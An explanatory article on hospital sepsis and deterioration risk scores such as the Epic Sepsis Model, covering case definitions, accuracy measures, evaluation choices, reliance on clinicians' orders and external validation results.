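# Sepsis and deterioration risk scores in electronic health records: accuracy, explanations, clinician reliance and harm

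## What are these scores, and how do they reach a clinician?

A sepsis or deterioration risk score is a number that hospital software calculates from a patient's record to estimate the patient's risk of becoming critically ill. Sepsis scores cover one condition, a damaging response to infection, while deterioration scores cover serious decline from any cause. The software runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the system that stores patients' measurements, test results, orders and notes. The software recalculates each patient's score every few minutes or every hour and notifies staff when the score passes a level the hospital has set. Hundreds of US hospitals run such software, and much of it comes from the EHR vendor Epic Systems.

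### Sepsis, and why hours matter

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, meaning that the body's reaction to an infection injures its own organs. About one in ten hospital patients with suspected infection and even modest organ dysfunction die. The death rate exceeds 40% in septic shock, in which patients need drugs to maintain their blood pressure and have high blood lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* gives figures of 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017.

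Treatment consists mainly of antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the case for a warning score rests on the belief that these work better when they start sooner. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) supports this belief with data from New York, which began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. Among 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals, each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, that means about 10.4% after an hour's delay. The study was observational, so differences between the patients whom staff treated quickly and slowly may explain part of the association. It also included only patients for whom staff had started a sepsis protocol within six hours of arrival,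 so the size of the benefit for patients whom nobody has recognized yet, the ones a score is supposed to help, is an inference.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antibiotics, ideally within an hour, for septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all of this advice as very low. A patient flagged only by a score will often belong to the "possible" group, so an alert alone justifies examining the patient but not yet starting treatment.

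### What counts as a case

Testing a sepsis score requires first deciding which patients had sepsis, and no laboratory test can settle that. Singer and the other members of a 19-person task force therefore based the Sepsis-3 definition on an existing scale, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A patient with suspected infection has sepsis if the total rises by 2 points or more. A fall in platelet count from normal to just below 100,000 per microliter is enough to meet that threshold.

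Identifying sepsis by computer also requires a rule for "suspected infection". Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's newer sepsis model at four US health systems. They counted an infection as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received at least two antibiotic doses, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after that order. The organ dysfunction had to appear between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. Because the label depends on what clinicians did, a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as a non-case if nobody ordered cultures or antibiotics.

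Researchers also apply Sepsis-3 in different ways. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a study with three hospitals around Boston, measured organ dysfunction with quick SOFA (qSOFA), a bedside short form that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A revision of the full scale, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. The two versions gave the same result on whether a patient had sepsis in 89.6% of cases. Some of the apparent error in any sepsis score therefore comes from disagreement about which patients had sepsis.

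Deterioration has no such consensus definition. Studies usually count deaths, cardiac arrests, or transfers to intensive care. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026), which studied patients already in intensive care, counted death, the start of drugs to support blood pressure, or the start of mechanical ventilation. These events are easier to find in a record than sepsis is, but several are also clinicians' decisions, and a transfer depends on a free bed as well as on the patient. A sepsis alert points to particular tests and drugs, whereas a deterioration alert doesn't identify a disease, so the clinician has to work out whether the patient is bleeding, has a failing heart, has sepsis, or is in no trouble at all.

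### From hand-counted points to fitted models

The oldest tool still in use, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) criteria, comes from a 1991 consensus conference that defined sepsis as infection plus SIRS. A patient meets the criteria with at least two of four signs: abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing, and an abnormal white cell count. Singer and colleagues dropped SIRS from the definition because many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever developing an infection, while one in eight intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure did not meet them. SIRS is still used for screening, and the 2026 guidelines recommend it, along with the early warning scores described next, over qSOFA.

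By the end of the twentieth century, several studies had shown that hours of abnormal vital signs commonly come before a cardiac arrest or death on the ward, according to *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*. The first early warning score appeared in 1997. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) adds up points for heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness, according to *Resuscitation in Oncology*. Britain's Royal College of Physicians issued a standard version, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. NEWS2 also includes oxygen saturation and runs from 0 to 20. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* reports that NHS England requires it in ambulances and acute hospitals.

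A nurse calculates NEWS2 by looking up the points for each vital sign in a table and adding them, so anyone can check the total. A heart rate of 40 or less, for example, earns 3 points. According to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a total of 7 or more calls for urgent review by a senior clinician. This simple method leaves out information. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* notes that NEWS2 has only two categories for inspired oxygen and ignores trends, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* says that it omits age, frailty and laboratory results. Experts chose its contents by judgement rather than by fitting a statistical model.

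Once hospitals kept these data electronically, developers could let past patients determine the weights. Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v1) in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which calculates a risk p from a patient's data x₁ to xₙ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Fitting the model means choosing the weights b that best reproduce earlier patients' outcomes. The penalty limits the size of the weights, which helps keep the model from fitting patterns peculiar to the hospitals that supplied the data. One of the inputs to ESM v1 was whether the patient had received antibiotics. This is a drawback in a warning system because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects infection.

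The second version (ESM v2) followed in 2022 and is a gradient-boosted tree model. Such a model builds many small decision trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. This calculation is too long to do by hand at the bedside. The trees can give a fast pulse more weight when blood pressure is low, whereas a plain weighted sum can do so only if someone adds that combination explicitly. Tuttle and colleagues report that ESM v2 uses 66 features, chosen from 900 candidates. Hospitals can also refit it to data from their own past patients, which is called local fine-tuning.

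Several other systems appear repeatedly in the research. Epic also makes the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), which scores general decline in adult inpatients from 0 to 100. eCART, from the University of Chicago, also predicts general deterioration. The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis system that researchers at Johns Hopkins developed and the company Bayesian Health sells. COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, and Sepsis Watch, from Duke University, are sepsis models that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

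CONCERN differs from the other scores because its main input is nurses' behavior. It draws on the timing and frequency of nurses' entries in the record, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). When a nurse takes vital signs in the middle of the night or withholds a scheduled drug, it suggests that the nurse is worried, and the calculated risk goes up.

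### One patient, from arrival to alert

Suppose a 70-year-old man with a fever and some confusion comes to the emergency department of a hospital that uses ESM v2. A nurse enters his temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate in the record and draws blood. The software produces its first score within minutes, but Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, because its own tests showed that these scores vary too much.

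The blood count arrives. Every 15 minutes, the model runs again on the record's current contents and returns a score from 0 to 100. Suppose his scores are 9, 18 and then 31. A higher score means more risk, but Tuttle and colleagues stress that it is not an absolute probability, so 31 does not mean a 31% chance of sepsis. In practice, the hospital's alert threshold is what matters. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating the model and leaves the final choice to each hospital. If the threshold here is 25, the third score triggers an alert.

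A nurse opens the chart, sees the score and a list of the data that contributed most to it, repeats the vital signs and calls a doctor. The doctor examines the patient, orders lactate and cultures, and decides whether an infection is likely enough to justify antibiotics. Some hospitals also call a "sepsis huddle", a bedside meeting of staff from several professions, which the 2026 guidelines suggest based on low-certainty evidence. If the staff conclude that the alert was false, the software may hold back further alerts on that patient for some hours, but it continues to calculate scores. At the University of Michigan, one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median stay produced 93 scores.

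A score helps or harms a patient only through what staff do in response, which depends partly on how the score reaches them. An interruptive alert opens a window over the clinician's work and requires a response before the work can continue. It is hard to overlook, but it takes the clinician's attention every time, whether or not it is correct.

A passive display puts the score, often colored, in a column of the patient list, where staff see it only if they look. CONCERN works this way, with a green, yellow or red mark updated every hour. Hospitals can also send alerts to a separate team, who check the chart and contact the bedside staff only if the warning seems real. Duke set up Sepsis Watch this way, with nurses from the rapid response team (critical-care staff who attend deteriorating ward patients) watching a dashboard and telephoning the emergency doctors. This spares the bedside staff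 many false alerts, but someone has to pay for the team.

A hospital can also run a model in silent mode, where the software calculates and stores scores without showing them to anyone. The Boston hospitals did this during the period that Tuttle and colleagues studied. Silent scores are useful for research because no clinician has acted on them.

### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 stays

At Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the ESM v2 threshold so that the model would flag 60% of septic stays before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of stays, and the model left 83% of the other stays unflagged. For 1,000 stays, these percentages give the following counts.

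| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the score flags, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the score does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here only 25 of 188, or 13%.

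The contrast arises because sepsis is rare. The 17% error rate applies to patients without sepsis, who outnumber those with it 23 to 1. If 200 of the 1,000 stays had involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given 120 true flags and 136 false ones, a PPV of 47%. The PPV at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the PPV at another with a different rate of sepsis, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both.

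The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is 1 divided by the PPV and expresses the PPV as workload. Here, staff would evaluate between seven and eight flagged stays for each true case. The table counts each stay once, even if the patient's score crossed the threshold several times. If staff must assess repeated alerts on the same patient, the count has to include those alerts.

The 41 cases also leave out some of Michigan's sepsis. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and those patients accounted for 30.1% of the septic stays. With them included, about 59 stays in 1,000 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of those in advance, or roughly 42%. The exclusion follows Epic's own advice and is reasonable for measuring how the model performs when it has usable data. A hospital that wants to know how much of its sepsis the model will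 catch early needs the lower figure of 42%.

The results in the table depend on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the model flags more of the 41 cases but also more of the 959 others. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. ESM v2 reached 0.82 at Michigan, so the septic stay had the higher score in 82 of 100 such pairs. The AUROC does not reflect how rare the condition is, so a model can have a high AUROC even when most of its flags are false.

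The AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the condition. If all of that model's predictions were halved, the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change, but every predicted risk would be half what it should be.

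Lead time is the interval between an alert and when the patient meets the definition of the event. For the cases that ESM v2 flagged correctly at Michigan, the median was 7.3 hours. Some of that time may be useless, because a doctor may suspect sepsis well before the patient meets the last criterion. Wong and colleagues therefore also measured the time from the alert to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. By this measure, the median hardly changed at Michigan, at 7.1 hours, but fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4 at Oregon Health & Science University.

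### How many hospitals use them

Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using ESM v2. More than 100 organizations were still using ESM v1, but no hospital count is given for that version. The models could reach more hospitals, since Epic has 43.7% of the US market for acute-care records and 56.9% of hospital beds, according to 2025 figures from the research firm KLAS cited in TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*.

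It is less clear how many of these hospitals have checked the scores on their own patients. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without internal validation, citing a national survey by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025. A local check matters because hospitals differ in the threshold they need, as well as in how accurate the score is. To flag 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. At Epic's suggested starting value of 25, Michigan would have flagged fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would have flagged more than 60% but with extra false alerts.

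## Why do studies of the same score report different accuracy?

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports three AUROCs for ESM v1 at the University of Michigan's hospital: 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47. An AUROC of 0.87 suggests a strong model, while 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. All three came from the same hospital stays and the same stored scores, and they differ only because the researchers changed which scores they counted.

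Much of the disagreement comes from three decisions researchers make before calculating accuracy: which patients to count as having sepsis, whether to judge the model once per stay or on every score, and when in the stay to stop counting scores. Accuracy also varies because hospitals treat different patients. The 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* reports that the case definition and the frequency of sepsis in the data strongly influence the measured performance of sepsis models in general, not just Epic's.

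### Which patients had sepsis?

To build ESM v1, Epic used billing codes to label past patients as septic or not septic. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. With these labels, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

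Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan and obtained 0.63. They counted a stay as septic if the patient either met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or had a diagnosis code plus two SIRS signs and one failing organ within six hours of each other. Seven percent of stays met this definition.

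Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to both parts of Epic's label. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so a bill is weak evidence of who was ill. A critic quoted by MedCity News (2021) said Epic had trained the model to find patients who would be billed for sepsis. Singh's second objection was that if onset is defined as the moment a clinician acts, the model learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians notice, at the time they notice it.

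Epic replied that the study had ignored the analysis and tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It also cited a preprint from University of Colorado Health, where the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use. In a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but it would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Kamran and colleagues also note that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

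Singh conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. That seems fair, and both results can be correct. But a hospital that buys a warning system wants to know which patients are becoming septic, and the Michigan label comes closer to that. It is unclear how much of the gap in accuracy the label explains, because Michigan's patients also differed from those in Epic's own tests.

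Epic has since changed its label to Sepsis-3. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition didn't exist when the company built its first model. Work on the new model began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared.

A study at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, isolates the effect of the label much better. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained ESM v2 silently on 198,494 hospital visits and stays, then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

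| Definition | Main requirements | Septic stays | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 (Medicare's quality measure) | Two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection and organ dysfunction | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC surveillance) | Culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

Someone who saw the 0.94 and the 0.85 in separate papers would probably conclude that one hospital had the better model. Which sepsis definition gives the better result also depends on the accuracy measure. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but at thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity, its PPV was 6.8%, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, which counts more than twice as many patients as septic.

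Switching to Sepsis-3 removed billing from the label, but patients whose sepsis nobody treated still count as non-cases. Suppose clinicians overlooked 10 more septic patients among the 1,000 Michigan stays tabulated earlier, and the model flagged five of them. Researchers would count those five as false alerts, even though a warning would help overlooked patients most, and would count the other five as correctly unflagged. The measured PPV would be 13% when the true PPV was 16%, but sensitivity would hardly change (25 of 41 measured, 30 of 51 in truth).

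When a model is in live use, its alerts can also cause patients to be counted as septic. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis. Those orders complete the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2026 study of four health systems and report that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to ESM v2. This is only partly reassuring, because ESM v1 had already been sending alerts at those sites and could have had the same effect. Running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, avoids this problem but not the problem of untreated cases. To identify those, doctors would have to read charts and judge who was septic, which is hard to do for 200,000 stays.

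### One result per stay, or one per score?

Tuttle and colleagues analyzed one set of ESM v2 scores in two ways. Their preprint covers 31,951 emergency visits and inpatient stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%) of them. The model was the general version, without local fine-tuning.

An encounter-level analysis, the usual kind in medical journals, gives each stay a single score. The researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score from the entire stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

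A prediction-level analysis measures how accurate the scores are at the time they are produced. For each hour, starting two hours after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62. The PPV was 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each true one.

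A hypothetical patient develops sepsis 40 hours after admission. Her score jumps to 30 in the third hour, falls back to about 10, reaches 28 about four hours before onset, and falls again. The encounter-level analysis uses only the score of 28 and counts one septic patient, correctly flagged. The prediction-level analysis uses 38 hourly checks. The early jump produces false alerts at two of them, because no sepsis followed within eight hours. The score of 28 correctly flags two of the eight checks in the last eight hours before onset, and the other six count as misses. The remaining 28 checks are correctly unflagged. For the same stay, the model has a perfect result by the first method, but a sensitivity of 25% and a PPV of 50% by the second.

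The first method improves the result in two ways here. First, one high score counts as a success, even if the scores around it are low. Second, the researchers can choose the eight-hour window only because they already know when sepsis began, which a nurse watching the score at the time doesn't know. False alerts earlier in a septic patient's stay fall outside that window and aren't counted.

The number of scores each patient gets also affects reported accuracy. Suppose a useless model gives every score a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, whatever the patient's condition. Over eight hours, a patient gets 32 scores, and the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis stayed less than 4.7 hours. A 4.7-hour stay produces about 19 scores and a 17% chance of a crossing. The useless model would thus seem to flag septic patients more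 often than others, only because they were scored more times.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that short stays among patients without sepsis inflated the AUROC in this way. Unequal observation time can also lower the AUROC. A quarter of their patients without sepsis stayed longer than 30 hours, and in 24 hours the useless model would flag 62% of patients. Many septic patients had fewer than eight hours of scores, because 72% of cases began within 12 hours of arrival. The net effect at Tufts is therefore hard to determine from the published figures.

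Differences in the comparison group probably also contribute. The encounter-level AUROC compares septic patients with all other patients, including many who went home from the emergency department within hours and never scored above 3. The hourly AUROC compares them with patients who were still in the hospital at the same hour, many of whom were also quite ill, which makes ranking harder.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 at Tufts is also larger than other researchers have found. Wong and colleagues found that AUROCs at four health systems fell from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.85 per score with a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues report a fall from 0.89 to 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Both studies used locally trained models, whereas Tufts did not. Tufts also used a different label. There is good evidence that the AUROC falls, but the size of the fall at Tufts may not apply elsewhere.

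The right unit of analysis depends on how staff use the score. If a hospital uses it to put patients on a watch list once per stay, the encounter-level analysis fits because it measures whether the model flagged the patient at some point before sepsis. It also avoids penalizing a useful alert for coming nine hours before onset when the prediction horizon is eight. If a nurse gets a message every time the score crosses the threshold, the prediction-level analysis describes her experience more closely, because each message separately demands her attention.

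The prediction-level result depends heavily on the horizon, though. At Michigan, with the same ESM v2 scores and threshold, Wong and colleagues found an NNE of 69 for sepsis within four hours, 35 within 12 hours, and 8 at any time during the stay. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that neither unit is definitive and recommend reporting both. Their objection to the mixed AUROC still seems sound, because a curve that combines sensitivity from an eight-hour window with specificity from a whole stay does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes, even though each measure is meaningful on its own.

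The study's own sepsis label may be unreliable because it relied on qSOFA. A septic patient whose kidneys or liver failed but whose breathing, blood pressure and mental state stayed normal would count as not septic, and a correct alert for that patient would count as false. The study also covered only eleven weeks in one regional system, and the researchers expect that local fine-tuning would have improved the results.

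### When the score follows the doctor's suspicion

The third decision concerns time. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The orders enter the record within minutes, and the model raises the score because it was trained on data in which patients with such orders were more likely than others to be labelled septic. At three o'clock the patient's blood pressure drops, and the patient now meets the sepsis criteria. A study that compares those two times would count the warning as nearly three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

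ESM v1 was susceptible to this problem because its inputs included antibiotics. In a logistic regression, each input multiplies the odds of sepsis by a fixed amount. If the weight for antibiotics were 1.5 (an invented figure), an antibiotic order would multiply the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A patient's calculated risk would rise from 2% to roughly 8% with no change in the patient's condition.

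Kamran and colleagues studied how much of the model's accuracy came from such information. They used 77,582 inpatient stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis by a combination of CDC and Medicare criteria. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, lactate or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

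| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any test or treatment order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who were already septic and under treatment, so its accuracy is an upper limit and can't be counted as prediction. In the last row, the PPV of 5% equals the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a clinician who picked patients at random would have had the same PPV. Among the individual orders, blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the first fluids.

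In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she suspected that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. But the earlier cut-offs also remove data that don't reflect this suspicion. Xi and Shroff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, point out that a lack of available data could explain the lower accuracy. A patient who has been in the hospital for two hours has few laboratory results, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

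Unequal observation time may also have contributed, this time to the model's disadvantage. Half of the septic patients met the sepsis criteria within five hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. Patients without sepsis therefore had far longer to receive a high score, unless someone ordered a test or treatment for them. This would help explain why the AUROC was 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. That figure is better read as a failure to show that the model can warn before clinicians act than as an exact measurement.

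A study at a second US health system similarly found that Epic's first model seems to predict sepsis long after clinicians have recognized it and acted, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Epic answered Kamran and colleagues by citing hospitals that had reported fewer deaths and faster antibiotics with the same model, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports. Those results describe what happened to patients after hospitals introduced alerts, but they do not show that the scores were informative before anyone suspected sepsis.

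### Does the argument hold for other models?

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) draws a general argument from the case of ESM v1. It distinguishes this case from ordinary data leakage, in which researchers accidentally give a model information from the future, such as a discharge code. An antibiotic order is in the record when the model runs, so a check for leakage won't flag it, but the order reflects a judgment someone has already made. Training reduces a model's errors on past patients, whether the model relies on signs of illness or signs that a doctor is worried. The model may then perform well on patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis, and poorly on patients whom they don't, or at a hospital where staff order fewer tests.

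Removing orders from the inputs may not solve this. A lactate result exists only because someone ordered the test, and nurses measure vital signs more often when they are concerned. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models given only administrative data and records of care-team activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

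The paper is a viewpoint with no original data, and Yang and colleagues name ESM v2 as an exception to the pattern seen with its predecessor. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians' first sepsis-related order, ESM v2's AUROCs fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Dutta and colleagues also conclude that accuracy held up before clinicians recognized sepsis, but their results are more mixed. Under Sepsis-3, accuracy did not drop when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. This is partly because they set Sepsis-3 onset at the culture or the antibiotics, so the two cut-offs nearly coincide. SEP-1 gives a fairer test because its onset depends on SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, and accuracy dropped only slightly under that definition. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, however, the Sepsis-3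 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the earlier cut-off also changed the mix of patients. That change may explain part of the fall in AUROC.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that reads text at emergency triage. The study divided 3,821 septic visits by whether staff had ordered sepsis screening within 30 minutes of triage. The model caught 97.5% of the cases in which they had and 76% of those in which they had not. This gap is what we would expect if the shortcut argument is right, but it could also arise because obviously ill patients are easier for both staff and the model to identify. The model still caught most of the cases that staff hadn't yet screened, although that result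 is hard to interpret without the false-alert rate in the same group.

The argument is therefore stronger as a reason to test each model than as a prediction that models will fail. Relying on clinicians' behavior also isn't always a defect. CONCERN uses nurses' charting patterns on purpose, and a score may be useful if it alerts a doctor to a nurse's worry that the doctor doesn't share. Such a score would be misleading only if it were presented as detecting a problem before any person did.

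Yang and colleagues would require three times for each patient to support that stronger claim: T*, when the record first contained enough evidence to recognize the change; t_AI, when the score crossed its threshold; and t_r, when clinicians first responded. The model detected the change first only if T* ≤ t_AI < t_r. To establish T*, reviewers must read the record as it stood at each hour, without knowing what happened next. An order is also an imperfect stand-in for t_r, because a doctor may be suspicious before writing anything down, and some orders are routine screening. None of the Epic studies described above had reviewers establish T*, so they can show that a score preceded an order, but not that it preceded a clinician's suspicion.

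### Questions to ask about a reported AUROC

- How did the researchers decide who had sepsis, and does their rule require that someone treated it?
- Which patients were in the comparison? At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 for everyone and 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.
- Does the figure describe stays or individual scores, and if scores, over what horizon?
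- Did septic and other patients have similar amounts of time in which to produce a high score?
- When did the researchers stop counting? The most informative cut-off for an early warning is the first related order, unless the label itself sets onset at that order.
- Were staff seeing the alerts during the study?
- Which version of the model was it, and had the hospital fine-tuned it? A result for ESM v1 says little about ESM v2, and a result for a fine-tuned ESM v2 may not apply to a hospital that installs the general version.
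- What were the sensitivity and PPV at the threshold the hospital would use? At Tufts, the model missed 38% of cases despite its AUROC of 0.86.

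## How accurate are the sepsis scores?

Independent researchers found Epic's first sepsis model much less accurate than the company had reported. The second model has roughly matched the company's figures in independent tests, although most of the patients it flags at practical thresholds don't have sepsis. The figures below measure accuracy once per stay, except those with a stated time horizon.

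### The first Epic model

The best-known test of ESM v1 is the 2021 Michigan study, in which Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report that the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12% at Michigan's threshold of 6. Of 1,000 such stays, 66 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 181 stays, 22 of them with sepsis, and miss the other 44 sepsis cases. TechTarget later reported that the model correctly flags sepsis risk 63% of the time, but that confuses the AUROC with the sensitivity, which was 33%.

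One hospital can be unusual, but Lyons, Hofford and colleagues tested ESM v1 on more than 800,000 stays at nine hospitals in one network (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2023). Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from Lyons and colleagues. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

The model was least accurate where sepsis was most common. At the two hospitals where 12% of stays involved sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56, while the two hospitals with rates below 5% both had 0.72. The hospitals in between didn't follow this pattern consistently (one with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, and one with 6.5% had 0.60). According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, accuracy was also lower at hospitals with more cancer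 patients and more patients with several diseases. These three factors tend to occur at the same hospitals, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. However, those hospitals have the least sepsis to detect.

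*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston in 2023. The threshold was again 6, and alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits. Over the whole hospital stay, the model alerted on 41% of the patients who had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, and the PPV was 31%. Those figures look better than Michigan's, but half of the alerts on septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. When only alerts followed by sepsis within six hours were counted, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV was 7.6%.

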